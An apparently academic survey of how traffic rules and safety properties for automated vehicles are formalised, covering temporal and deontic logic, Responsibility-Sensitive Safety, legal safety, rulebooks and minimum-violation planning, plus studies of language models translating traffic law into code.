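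The system uses calculations, not the logic, to determine whether overtaking is safe. It queries a record of the drive, including speeds, accelerations and positions, and calculates, for example, whether the distance is safe. One overtaking manoeuvre of 11.1 seconds yields 222 snapshots, and the researchers prepared 694 queries for the whole set of overtaking rules. A traffic rule in deontic form can thus include a condition that closely resembles a system property.

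To test whether the system interpreted words like "safely" correctly, Bhuiyan and colleagues compared its decisions with those of human drivers and driver trainers. The decisions matched in about 85% of clear cases and 59% of borderline ones. The second figure is above the roughly 50% that the researchers had expected for borderline cases, which people find hard to judge.

In ordinary temporal logic, rule 140 can be written in one line:

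□ (the car overtakes → clear view ∧ can overtake safely)

If the record shows whether each condition holds, this formula and the three-line encoding classify the same overtaking manoeuvres as violations. The formula contains no permission, and it states the exception as an ordinary requirement on anyone who overtakes.

### Writing exceptions into the formula

Manas and Paschke make this reply in general. They argue that temporal logic suits driving better because it handles time directly, and that exceptions fit into its formulas. Their example starts from the duty to stop before the line at a red light and adds an exception for emergency vehicles:

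□ (at the junction ∧ red light → stopped before the line ∨ (priority vehicle behind ∧ the car crosses the line))

The added "or" works as a permission: with an ambulance behind, the formula is true whether the car stays at the line or crosses it. This permits too much, since Article 34 of the Vienna Convention requires drivers to make way for such vehicles. A driver who stays at the line and blocks the ambulance still satisfies the formula, so the duty to make way needs a separate formula.

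Alves and Schwammberger also mention the green arrow, which lets drivers turn at a red light if there is enough space, and traffic lights that are out of order, where a car needs another rule so that it does not wait forever. For each exception, an engineer has to revise the temporal formula for red lights and check it again. In a defeasible encoding, the engineer adds a rule and specifies which rules it defeats, without changing the old rules. This encoding also records which rule was defeated, whereas the temporal formula only shows that a car crossing a red light to make way for an ambulance complied.

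Some exceptions apply to nearly every traffic rule. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act bans endangering or impeding traffic. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it is also an implicit exception to the specific rules when doing what they permit or require would cause danger. An engineer who writes exceptions into formulas would have to add "unless this would endanger or impede traffic" to every formula in the rulebook.

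The two approaches also differ when information is missing. If a car's microphones fail and it cannot tell whether a siren is sounding, it cannot determine whether the exception in the temporal formula applies. A defeasible system concludes that the car must stop and withdraws that conclusion if it receives evidence of an ambulance. In classical logic, on which temporal logic builds, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion.

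These are good reasons to store a traffic code in defeasible form, but they do not show that the temporal formula gives the wrong verdict on any run. With full information and a finite list of exceptions, an engineer can get the same verdicts from either form. Traffic law also suits such lists. Prakken finds the Dutch regulations rather precise by legal standards, partly because road users need clear rules to coordinate.

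Different logics can also be combined. In *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, Chan, Li and colleagues bring temporal, deontic and defeasible reasoning into a single system.

### "Generally" and other vague words

Traffic rules that are precise by legal standards still leave much open to interpretation. Dutch drivers must keep as far to the right as possible, which Prakken takes to mean as far as is reasonable in the current traffic rather than right against the kerb. They may use the hard shoulder only in an emergency, so someone must judge what counts as an emergency. By contrast, he thought in 2017 that automated vehicles could already follow the Dutch version of the rule that drivers must be able to stop within the stretch of road they can see.

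A traffic rule can be vague even when it concerns only speed, as one of Prakken's cases shows. Police in California stopped a self-driving Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety. The rule the car was held to have broken forbids impeding the "normal and reasonable" movement of traffic, except where low speed is necessary for safe operation.

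A method for handling words such as "generally" appears in *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms into Formal Representations*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer (2022). Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center worked with a car manufacturer, a law firm and a software company to formalise German rules for motorway driving, including section 4(1), under which the following distance must "generally" be large enough. Nobody can list every exception this wording allows, but lawyers can name some situations in which the duty certainly does not apply and others in which it certainly does.

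The researchers therefore define the word twice. Their necessary condition, without which the duty cannot apply, is that neither vehicle is driving in a convoy. Their sufficient condition, under which the duty certainly applies, adds a speed above 10 m/s, which leaves out cars moving off after a wait in traffic. Each condition goes into its own formula:

- Certain compliance: whenever one vehicle is behind another and the necessary condition holds, the distance is large enough.
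- Certain violation: at some point one vehicle is behind another, the sufficient condition holds, and the distance is not large enough.

| Case | Certain compliance | Certain violation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large enough gap at 30 m/s | True | False | Complied |
| Short gap in a convoy | True | False | Complied |
| Short gap at 5 m/s, moving off from a queue | False | False | Open |
| Short gap at 30 m/s | False | True | Violated |

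Both are ordinary formulas without deontic operators. Vagueness therefore does not require a special logic, as long as the engineer accepts a third verdict for cases a lawyer has to decide. A later court ruling on cars moving off at low speed would leave fewer cases undecided, and the engineer would only have to change a condition.

How much remains undefined depends on the traffic code. Westhofen and colleagues formalised 111 rules, 62% of them completely. The rules used more than 600 terms, of which fewer than 60 could not be fully defined, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts. These terms left the other 38% of the rules incomplete.

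### What language models do with "may" and "unless"

Such work takes lawyers and engineers a long time, so researchers have tried using language models for it. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate twenty rules from German court decisions about the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The most successful method prompted the model to identify who must or may do what, then describe the traffic scene, before writing the code. This method got 75% of the rules right, compared with 60% for direct translation from ordinary English and 55% for translation from a version in near-Logical English. GPT-4.1 is an old model by now, so newer models can probably do better.

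Five of the twenty rules are permissions, for example that a driver may drive across a line marking the edge of the carriageway. Each method handled most of them: the staged prompt all five, direct translation four and near-Logical English three. All three methods failed on two other rules. One, that crossing the solid line does not violate the separate ban on overtaking, has a less familiar form. It does not oblige, forbid or permit anything, but only specifies which prohibition a driver has not broken. The other, that a pedestrian crossing the road may trust that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane, is about what someone may assume.

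The model handled many exceptions introduced by "unless", but it did not consistently specify which of two conflicting rules takes precedence. It tended to leave vague terms as they were, producing a predicate for safe distance without a number. It also tended to turn instructions like "Stop until the light turns green" into fixed prohibitions, because Prolog has no temporal operators. The 2021 formulas had the opposite problem, since they kept the order of events but lost the permission.

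*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the driving requirements in Chinese law into mandatory and prohibitive ones, with no class for permissions. This suits the researchers' onboard monitor, since nobody can violate a permission. They had difficulty identifying the traffic situations to which a provision applies. Before training, a small language model found 96% of the situations that a provision covers, but only 19% of the situations it named were correct. For instance, it tied provisions that mention traffic lights to junctions even when the law did not. After the researchers trained it on a structured list of situations, the share of correct ones rose to 76%, with almost no loss of coverage. The researchers report that the accuracy of the resulting requirements rose by 36.9% for mandatory and 38.2% for prohibitive ones.

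### Exceptions to the safe distance

The argument from logical form also requires system properties to be free of exceptions and vagueness, but the standard example, following distance, does not meet this requirement. The sentence about following distance contains the word "generally", which allows exceptions, and the formula R_G1 from 2020 adds another for the three seconds after a vehicle cuts in. The wording "large enough" is also partly open. Westhofen and colleagues could define the shortest stopping distance only in part, because it depends on the road surface, tyres, weather and temperature.

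R_G2 forbids abrupt braking except when the gap is already too short. In that case it sets no limit on braking, which amounts to permission to brake hard.

Deontic logic is useful even for a rule as simple as not hitting anyone. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) examines a rule from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that a car must not hit another from behind. If the rule is written as a simple obligation to avoid such a collision, it still applies when the collision has become unavoidable through no fault of the car, and no controller can then obey it. The paper instead proposes an obligation not to bring about a collision deliberately. This obligation lapses by itself when a collision is unavoidable, because a car cannot deliberately bring about something that would happen whatever it did. By contrast, the temporal formula "never hit a vehicle from behind" is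 false whenever such a collision occurs, regardless of fault.

These complications could be assigned to the duty, leaving the property as an inequality between two distances. Priority from the right can be simplified in the same way. Its 2022 form is a formula in which, under certain conditions, the ego vehicle's speed is zero at the next step. It contains no permission, exception or vague word. Engineers can state either requirement as a norm for drivers or as a condition on runs, and its logical form depends on that choice.

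*An Algebraic Approach for Action Based Default Reasoning* draws another distinction from deontic logic, between what ought to be, as in "the fence ought to be white", and what someone ought to do or not do, as in "killing is forbidden". This distinction does not reliably separate system properties from traffic rules. It fits some cases, since a safe gap is a state and overtaking is an action. But keeping to the right and driving below the speed limit are also states, and both are ordinary traffic rules, while braking abruptly is an action that engineers limit for comfort.

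Only the free choice, as in "may enter", seems to have no counterpart among the system properties. No run can violate it, so it is not a requirement on the vehicle and cannot help to classify requirements. It can, however, be used to test the other requirements. Suppose an engineer sets the minimum gap for entering a roundabout, d_left, at 150 metres. In steady traffic with a vehicle every 100 metres, the car would wait at the entrance all day without breaking a rule, unable to use its permission to enter.

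## Whether collision avoidance can be specified without traffic rules

"Do not collide" looks like the clearest system property of all. It mentions no sign, light or junction, and engineers would want it even in a country without a traffic code. This suggests another way to classify requirements: a system property would be one that engineers can specify and guarantee without traffic rules. Collision avoidance is the obvious test case, and there is an argument that it fails:

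1. Whether two vehicles collide depends only on where they are.
2. No vehicle can avoid every collision regardless of what others do.
3. A guarantee against collisions therefore needs assumptions about other road users.
4. The leading designs take many of these assumptions from traffic rules.
5. So the guarantee depends on traffic rules, even though the requirement doesn't mention them.

### What a guarantee needs

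Sogokon and colleagues write collision avoidance as one inequality:

□ (distance between vehicle and obstacle ≥ d_min)

Anyone with a record of positions can check whether a run satisfies this formula, without knowing who had priority. Engineers can therefore state and monitor the requirement without traffic rules.

A guarantee is harder because it covers every run that could happen. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, call an action absolutely safe if no accident can ever follow it. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Their counterexample to absolute safety is a car on a busy highway, surrounded by other cars. It can't stop another car from driving into it. Such positions arise on every highway with more than two lanes, so a car required to be absolutely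 safe could not leave the car park. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, give a simpler example, in which another driver crashes into the back of the automated vehicle.

Measuring accident rates instead of seeking guarantees takes an enormous amount of driving. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, cites an estimate of 275 million test kilometres without a collision just to show that automated vehicles cause no more deaths than human drivers. A fleet of 100 vehicles would need 12.5 years of driving day and night, and would have to start again after every software change. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a thousandfold improvement on human drivers, and calculate that demonstrating it would take about 30 billion miles. Such statistics also rest on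 the assumption that other road users will behave as they did during the tests.

Another option is to weaken the requirement. Koschi and Althoff mention passive safety, which only requires the automated vehicle to be at rest when a collision occurs. A shuttle moving at 1.4 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² stops within 0.3 seconds and 20 centimetres, so it could plausibly meet this requirement by assuming only a limit on how fast others can move. A car at 30 m/s needs six seconds to stop, and a vehicle in the next lane can swerve into it in about one second, so at motorway speeds even passive safety relies on other drivers staying in their lanes.

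A guarantee for ordinary traffic therefore has the form of a conditional:

assumptions about others → □ (no collision)

*Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues, 2019) uses this assume-guarantee form to write part of RSS in signal temporal logic. The designs below differ mainly in where the assumption comes from.

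### Legal safety

A vehicle is legally safe if it causes no collision as long as other road users behave lawfully. Vanholme and colleagues used the idea in 2013 for automated driving on motorways. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, extended it to city traffic with a safety layer that works with any motion planner. The layer repeats the same steps throughout the drive:

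- The planner proposes a trajectory.
- The layer calculates every place that each other road user could reach by driving or walking lawfully.
- It looks for a fail-safe trajectory, which branches off the proposed one, avoids all these places and ends in a state where the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely.
- If the check succeeds, the vehicle follows the next part of the proposal. Otherwise it follows the last fail-safe trajectory that passed.

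Pek tested the method in more than a hundred runs with a BMW 7 Series and in simulations based on recorded city traffic. The vehicle executed only safe trajectories, even when the planner ignored all other road users. Althoff said in an announcement by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2020) that the layer caused no loss of driving performance in the simulations. These results support the method but are weaker evidence for the assumptions, because the test car faced foam obstacles and simulated cars and pedestrians, and the people in the recorded traffic could not react to the simulated vehicle.

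Koschi and Althoff list the assumptions behind the prediction, with a source for each:

| Source | What the prediction assumes about others |
|---|---|
| Physics, in one case with an ISO standard | Limited acceleration and braking; limited speed; weaker acceleration at high speed |
| Physics and the Vienna Convention | Limited steering angle and no turning round within a lane |
| Vienna Convention | Keep to the speed limit; do not reverse; do not drive too slowly; stay on permitted parts of the road; respect priority; change lanes only where allowed; keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle |

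Seven of the eleven come from the Convention alone. The last of the seven is the duty to keep a safe following distance. This duty is the standard example of a system property, but here it is a traffic rule for the people behind.

Engineers can adjust these assumptions or switch them off. For example, they can multiply the speed limit by 1.2, so that the prediction allows for cars doing 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. If they leave a rule out, the prediction includes more possible movements, so the guarantee covers more behaviour by others but the ego vehicle has less room to drive. The rules in this design allow the vehicle to move but do not make it safer.

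### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS starts from the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law that deals with compensation for harm. A driver must take reasonable care, and this includes making reasonable assumptions about others, since nobody could drive while expecting the worst of everyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn the duty into five principles:

- Do not hit the car in front.
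- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Right of way is given, not taken.
- Be careful where you cannot see far.
- If you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

For the first principle they calculate a safe distance. In the notation used earlier for R_G1, it is:

d = v·t + ½a·t² + (v + a·t)²/2b − v₁²/2b₁

A negative result counts as zero. The formula differs from R_G1 in that it accounts for the follower accelerating at rate a during the reaction time t. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, with t = 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and b₁ = 10.5 m/s², the distance is 30 + 1 + 85.3 − 42.9, or about 73 metres. Without the acceleration, it would be about 62 metres.

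When the gap falls below d, the follower must make a "proper response", which means accelerating by at most a during the reaction time and then braking at b or harder until the gap is large enough again. The driver ahead must not brake harder than b₁. Cars in the same lane can collide only after the gap has fallen below d, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the response to work. A follower who always responds properly therefore never hits the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the argument to sideways movement and show that if everyone responds properly, nobody collides. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for movement along the lane.

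The proof assumes that the car ahead brakes no harder than b₁, which is neither a physical fact nor an ordinary traffic rule. The car ahead may well be able to brake harder, and if it does, the proof fails. An engineer could avoid the assumption by treating the car ahead as if it could stop instantly, as Bozga and Sifakis did in 2022. The distance in the example then rises to 116 metres, and a lane of 4.5-metre cars would carry about 890 an hour instead of 1,380. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this approach as too defensive for normal traffic and want regulators to set b₁, so that all drivers know what they may assume.

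RSS treats priority at junctions as an input. If the driver without priority can still stop before the other road, the situation counts as safe and the driver with priority may carry on normally. A green light gives a driver priority but doesn't determine who is to blame. Under the RSS principle that priority is "given, not taken", a driver approaching on green from far enough away must brake for a car that had a red light and is stuck in the junction.

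Priority also changes what a driver may assume about pedestrians. If a woman is standing at the edge of a zebra crossing with a red pedestrian light, RSS lets a driver with a green light pass at normal speed on the assumption that she will stay there. If the same woman, with the same physical abilities, were standing in a residential street where pedestrians have priority, the driver would have to be able to stop at least 50 centimetres from her. She could get that far by accelerating at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slowing down at the same rate.

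Some authors keep RSS separate from traffic law. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively, and leaves general traffic laws out of its scope. This separation is reasonable for following distance but less convincing for junctions, where RSS cannot determine the proper response until a sign, a light or a priority rule establishes which road has right of way.

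### Rights-based responsibility

In their 2024 paper, Bozga and Sifakis make each vehicle responsible for the free space that traffic rules assign to it, a principle they call rights-based responsibility. Each vehicle assumes that others nearby follow traffic regulations. As in their 2022 work, the proof that vehicles do not collide depends on their free spaces never overlapping.

Crossing a main road from a side road with a yield sign shows how the space is assigned. The ego vehicle may go if

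V·t + B(V) ≤ d

where V is the speed limit on the main road, t is the time the ego vehicle needs to cross and get clear, and d is the distance of the approaching car from the crossing point. The condition assumes that the other car drives no faster than V and leaves it enough room to brake afterwards. If V is 15 m/s, crossing takes 4 seconds and cars brake at 5 m/s², the approaching car must be at least 60 + 22.5 = 82.5 metres away.

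If the ego vehicle detects no car, it must assume that one is at the limit of its view, driving at the speed limit. A hedge that cuts the view to 70 metres would therefore keep it waiting at the sign, even if the road were empty, until someone trimmed the hedge or lowered the speed limit.

The room for braking also allows for some speeding in practice. A car 82.5 metres away travelling at 20 m/s instead of 15 would go 80 metres in four seconds, so it would pass just behind the ego vehicle without braking. At 25 m/s it would arrive after 3.3 seconds, and its driver would have to slow down. The proof applies to neither case, because both drivers are breaking the speed limit.

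Some assumptions in the proof come from neither physics nor law. Each vehicle must have at most one junction or merge in view ahead, and the part of its route it can see must never shrink. Sudden fog could violate the second assumption even if everyone obeyed the law.

Bozga and Sifakis's design depends on traffic rules more than legal safety does. When Koschi and Althoff leave out a rule, their prediction still works but becomes more cautious. Without priority rules, Bozga and Sifakis could not decide which of two vehicles gets the space in the junction.

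### A car waiting at a side road

Removing a rule shows how much a guarantee relies on it. Suppose the ego vehicle drives along a main road at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Another car stands at the line of a side road, where it has to yield. It is 2 metres from the ego vehicle's path and can accelerate at 2 m/s², so it could enter that path 1.4 seconds after setting off. The paths of the two cars overlap for 5 metres and the ego vehicle is 5 metres long, so the ego vehicle must travel 10 metres from the start of the overlap to clear it.

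If the ego vehicle may assume that the driver of the waiting car will yield, the car's predicted positions end at the line, and the ego vehicle passes at 15 m/s.

If the other driver may ignore the duty to yield, the ego vehicle must always be able either to stop before the overlap or to get clear within 1.4 seconds. At 15 m/s it needs 22.5 metres to stop. From the last point where it can still stop, it has 32.5 metres to go, which takes 2.2 seconds. Driving more slowly doesn't solve the problem:

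| Steady speed | Distance to stop | Distance to get clear from the last stopping point | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | 22.5 m | 32.5 m | 2.2 s |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 20 m | 2.0 s |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 12.5 m | 2.5 s |

At any steady speed, the ego vehicle needs at least two seconds. Accelerating at 2.5 m/s² from the last stopping point reduces this to about 1.6 seconds, which is still too long. The ego vehicle therefore has to stop and wait as long as the other car stands there. If the other driver obeys the sign and waits for the ego vehicle to pass, neither car ever moves.

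A compromise is to rely on the rule until someone visibly breaks it. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* proposes this for set-based prediction. The prediction contains only lawful behaviour, but drops a rule once a road user violates it. In the example, the ego vehicle drives past at 15 m/s but brakes if the other car crosses the line. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop before the other car's path if it is at least 22.5 metres away at that moment. If it is only 15 metres away, it reaches the path at 8.7 m/s (31 km/h).

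Under Bozga and Sifakis's condition, the driver on the side road depends on a different rule, the speed limit. To pull out safely, she has to trust that traffic on the main road obeys the limit, but not that it will yield to her.

### Assumptions from physics and observation

Three of the eleven assumptions in Koschi and Althoff's list come from physical limits rather than traffic rules, and an engineer could try to use only these. On a two-lane country road, however, an oncoming car whose tyres can provide 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration can move 3.5 metres to the side in 0.9 seconds. Under a prediction based on physics alone, every oncoming car could therefore be in the ego vehicle's lane about a second later. The guarantee would be valid, but the vehicle could hardly use the road. *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* gives the same reason for restricting predictions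 to lawful behaviour, since considering every possible movement can unnecessarily block large parts of the road.

Observed behaviour is a more promising source. IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, lists assumptions that a safety model has to make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, expressed as limits on quantities such as speed, acceleration, braking and response time. The standard does not set values for these limits, so engineers can take them from measurements of real traffic. This works well for b₁ in the RSS formula, because researchers can measure how hard people brake without consulting a traffic code.

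A limit on acceleration works less well in the junction example. The waiting car can pull out at an ordinary rate, so no reasonable limit would keep it behind the line. An engineer would have to rely on the observation that drivers at yield signs nearly always wait, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. The specification would no longer contain the traffic rule, but the rule would still be the main reason drivers wait, so the engineer would have to collect new data if the authorities removed the sign.

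Observations of traffic can also test assumptions that engineers have taken from law. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked recordings of human traffic against two of the RSS principles and found few violations, provided they assumed fast reactions. Maierhofer and colleagues found that more than a third of vehicles on German motorways followed more closely than R_G1 allows. The results may be compatible, because RSS applies to how a driver responds once the gap is too short, while R_G1 counts the short gap itself as a violation. The two studies also used different recordings and parameters.

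Koschi and Althoff anticipate the objection that nobody can restrict what other people do. They answer that a guarantee that assumes others behave legally is better than no guarantee, and they say most probabilistic methods offer none. This is a fair defence as long as engineers state the assumptions along with the guarantee, because "never causes an accident" is a much stronger claim without them.

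### Duties of others and duties of the ego vehicle

A more basic objection is that the argument, even if it is entirely correct, does not affect the classification. The duty to yield appears on the left side of the conditional, as an assumption about another driver. The right side, the requirement on the ego vehicle, still mentions only distances. Similarly, a building code can assume a maximum wind speed without requiring anyone to keep the wind below it. Collision avoidance can therefore depend on traffic rules and remain a system property.

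This objection is correct for a single vehicle. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) even separates the RSS distance from the duties that came with it. The paper uses the distance to detect dangerous moments in 24 kinds of motorway scenario, such as a car cutting in or braking ahead, and explicitly leaves out responsibility. The number b₁ remains in the formula, where it helps to measure danger rather than assign blame.

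Assumptions about other road users are harder to separate from the ego vehicle's guarantee when traffic is considered as a whole, because the other road users also make assumptions about the ego vehicle. Koschi and Althoff note that no collisions occur if every road user adheres to legal safety, and this holds only because each driver behaves as the others assume. An automated vehicle that ignored priority might still meet its own guarantee by braking hard at the last moment, but it would violate the assumption on which the other driver's guarantee depends.

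Assumptions about others can also produce lawful conduct without a separate rule for the ego vehicle. If a car on the main road has priority, its predicted behavior includes driving through the junction. The ego vehicle must stay out of every place that car could reach, so it waits at the side road even if it hasn't been programmed to yield. But this covers only part of the traffic code. At a red light with nobody in sight and a clear view, collision avoidance doesn't require the ego vehicle to stop. An engineer who wants it to stop has to add the rule as a separate requirement.

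### Blame and prevention

Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that RSS focuses on ensuring that the automated vehicle does not cause accidents, instead of on avoiding accidents altogether. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) similarly describes the model as an attempt to prevent only accidents for which the car would be blamed. The paper adds that any such policy must never blame someone who follows it and must blame at least one party in every accident. Without the second condition, a policy could have no rules at all, which would make all drivers blameless but prevent no accidents.

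RSS's condition that someone is always to blame for an accident answers part of the criticism. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every accident requires a violation, no accidents happen when everyone complies. In that case, avoiding blame also means avoiding accidents.

Real drivers don't all comply, and RSS's fifth principle covers those who don't. Suppose a car drifts sideways towards the ego vehicle and does not correct its course. The ego vehicle must then look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving away, that would prevent a collision if the other car carried on as it was. If one exists, the ego vehicle must perform it, even though the other driver is at fault.

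However, the duty begins only once the situation is dangerous and the other driver has failed to respond properly. The manoeuvre must also respect the ego vehicle's duties towards everyone else, so that avoiding one accident doesn't cause another. RSS therefore requires a reaction to misconduct but little preparation for it. In the pedestrian example, the driver may pass the woman at the red light at normal speed, and if she steps out too late for the car to stop, she is responsible under the model. A careful human driver who saw that she was drunk would slow down beforehand.

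Whether this is a defect depends on what people want from automated vehicles. Reimann and colleagues quote the safety vision of the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations, under which automated vehicles shall not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" accidents that injure or kill people. Like RSS, this wording emphasizes causing accidents. But a drunk pedestrian stepping into the road is foreseeable, and slowing down would often prevent the accident, so the criticism still has some merit.

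One way to narrow the gap between avoiding blame and preventing collisions is to make other drivers' behavior match the assumptions. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes driver-assistance systems that brake preventively in human-driven cars, so that these cars also keep the RSS distances. A driver who might otherwise have responded too late would then comply, and the guarantee would hold in more real traffic.

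### Traffic rules as guardrails

In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) give traffic rules the most prominent place of all, comparing them to guardrails for automated driving. They write that many rules are currently implicit in scattered parts of a vehicle's software. They want developers to provide the rules explicitly in one central place and use formal methods to ensure compliance. Their reasons include liability and public trust. They hold that a vehicle's compliance can be "fully controlled" unless other road users break the rules.

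The dependence argument is another reason to keep the rules in one place. In a design like Koschi and Althoff's, the planner must obey a priority rule, and the prediction must be based on other drivers obeying it too. If an engineer adapted a car for a country with different priority rules but updated only the planner, the car would yield correctly but would predict that other drivers will yield when they have no duty to. If the planner and the prediction shared one copy of the rule, the engineer would update both at once.

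Making traffic rules central to a specification only partly makes road safety a matter of compliance. If everyone kept a safe distance, stayed able to stop within the visible road and respected priority, few collisions would occur except those caused by technical failures or sudden illness. Compliance prevents so many collisions because traffic codes already contain duties to avoid them. A code with only signs and priority rules would do nothing to prevent rear-end collisions.

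"Fully controlled" also describes how the ego vehicle behaves, not what happens to its passengers. In the junction example, the ego vehicle passes the side road at a lawful speed and brakes as soon as the other car pulls out. If the other car pulls out 15 metres ahead and stops in the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle will hit it at 31 km/h without having broken any rule.

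## Whether system properties take priority over traffic rules

Suppose a truck has broken down in a car's lane. The car can pass only by crossing a solid line, and nothing is coming the other way. Most human drivers would carefully cross the line. If the truck had come into view too late for the car to stop, hardly anyone would want the car to stay in its lane and crash.

Such cases suggest that a vehicle must never violate a system property but may break a traffic rule when the two conflict. Bozga and Sifakis do not propose this, and they do not rank their twelve formulas. Testing the idea requires a notation for priorities.

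### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a notation they used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. A rulebook consists of:

- a finite set of requirements, which may come from law, ethics, local custom or engineering;
- for each requirement r, a function that assigns every run x a number r(x) ≥ 0, which is zero if x complies fully and grows with the violation;
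- a priority order, which may rank one requirement above another, rank them equally, or leave the pair unranked.

A run x is at least as good as a run y if, for every requirement that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked requirement that x violates less. When neither run is at least as good as the other, the rulebook leaves the choice to whoever builds the vehicle.

How a violation is measured determines what a car does once it has to break a requirement. If a car scores 0 for keeping to a 45 km/h speed limit and 1 for any violation, slowing down after it has exceeded the limit does not improve its score. Censi and colleagues suggest measuring the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. With the product, two seconds at up to 55 km/h count the same as ten seconds at up to 47 km/h. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic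 energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car still brakes when it cannot avoid a collision.

In a rulebook, any requirement can be broken, because sometimes every available run ends in a collision and the vehicle still has to choose one. This leaves at most a weaker version of the proposal, in which system properties rank above traffic rules.

### Three ways to deal with the truck

Suppose the truck leaves 1.4 metres of the lane free, the car is 1.8 metres wide, and the engineer wants a 1-metre gap between them. The car can wait, pass with a half-metre gap, or pass with the full metre.

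| Path | Collision | Clearance missing | Distance over the line | No progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass closely | 0 | 0.5 m | 0.9 m | 0 |
| Pass widely | 0 | 0 | 1.4 m | 0 |

Avoiding collisions and keeping clear of the truck are system properties, and staying behind the line is a traffic rule. Making progress is neither, since it is the purpose of the trip. The best path depends on the order:

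| Priority order, highest first | Best path |
|---|---|
| Collision, clearance, line, progress | Wait |
| Collision, clearance, progress, line | Pass widely |
| Collision, progress, line, clearance | Pass closely |
| Collision, progress, then clearance and line unranked | Either way of passing |

The orders in the top two rows both place the system properties above the traffic rule, as the proposal requires, but the car waits under one and passes under the other. They differ only in whether progress ranks above the traffic rule. A stationary car satisfies both system properties, so neither requires breaking the rule. The truck example therefore supports the proposal less than it seems to.

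The proposal works better when the car cannot stop. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double solid line, and rank avoiding the collision above obeying the line. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a scooter rider fell from the bike lane onto the road in front of a Waymo car, which swerved into the next lane and nearly reached oncoming traffic.

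### Planning with the smallest violation

Minimum-violation planning chooses a run that violates the requirements as little as possible, given their priorities. If the priorities rank every pair of requirements, the planner compares runs lexicographically. It first minimizes the violation of the highest-ranked requirement, then uses each lower-ranked requirement only to choose among runs that tie on all those above it.

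In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) built a minimum-violation planner for situations in which an ordinary planner finds no run that satisfies every requirement. This can happen because another driver has broken a rule or the requirements are too strict. They recommend that a safety operator or an automatic check approve each deliberate violation. Without approval, the vehicle carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

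A strict lexicographic comparison can turn on trivial differences. A run with violations of 3.005 and 100 beats one with violations of 3.006 and 2, although the difference in the higher-ranked requirement hardly matters. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into levels and compare the levels. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and avoiding collisions ranks above making progress, which ranks above staying in lane:

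| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Pass without returning | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Pass without returning, slightly further ahead | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane with little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collide | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The score is 32 times the collision level, plus 4 times the progress level, plus the lane level. The worst progress and lane levels, 6 and 3, together add 27 points, which is less than the 32 that a collision adds. The planner can therefore minimise a single number and still keep the order of priority.

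In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, this method took an average of 0.38 seconds per plan. Optimising one requirement after another took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When both methods found a solution, the quality was nearly the same.

The scenarios used twelve ranked requirements. The last column below sorts them by the 2021 definitions.

| Rank | Requirement | Category |
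|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay within the car's limits on speed and steering angle | System property |
| 2 | Avoid collisions | System property |
| 3 | Make way for an ambulance | Traffic rule |
| 4 | Keep a fixed distance from obstacles | System property |
| 5 | Keep a safe following distance | System property |
| 6 | Stay in lane | Traffic rule |
| 7 | Respect priority at junctions | Traffic rule |
| 8 and 9 | Keep to speed limits | Traffic rules |
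| 10 | Do not hold up traffic | Traffic rule |
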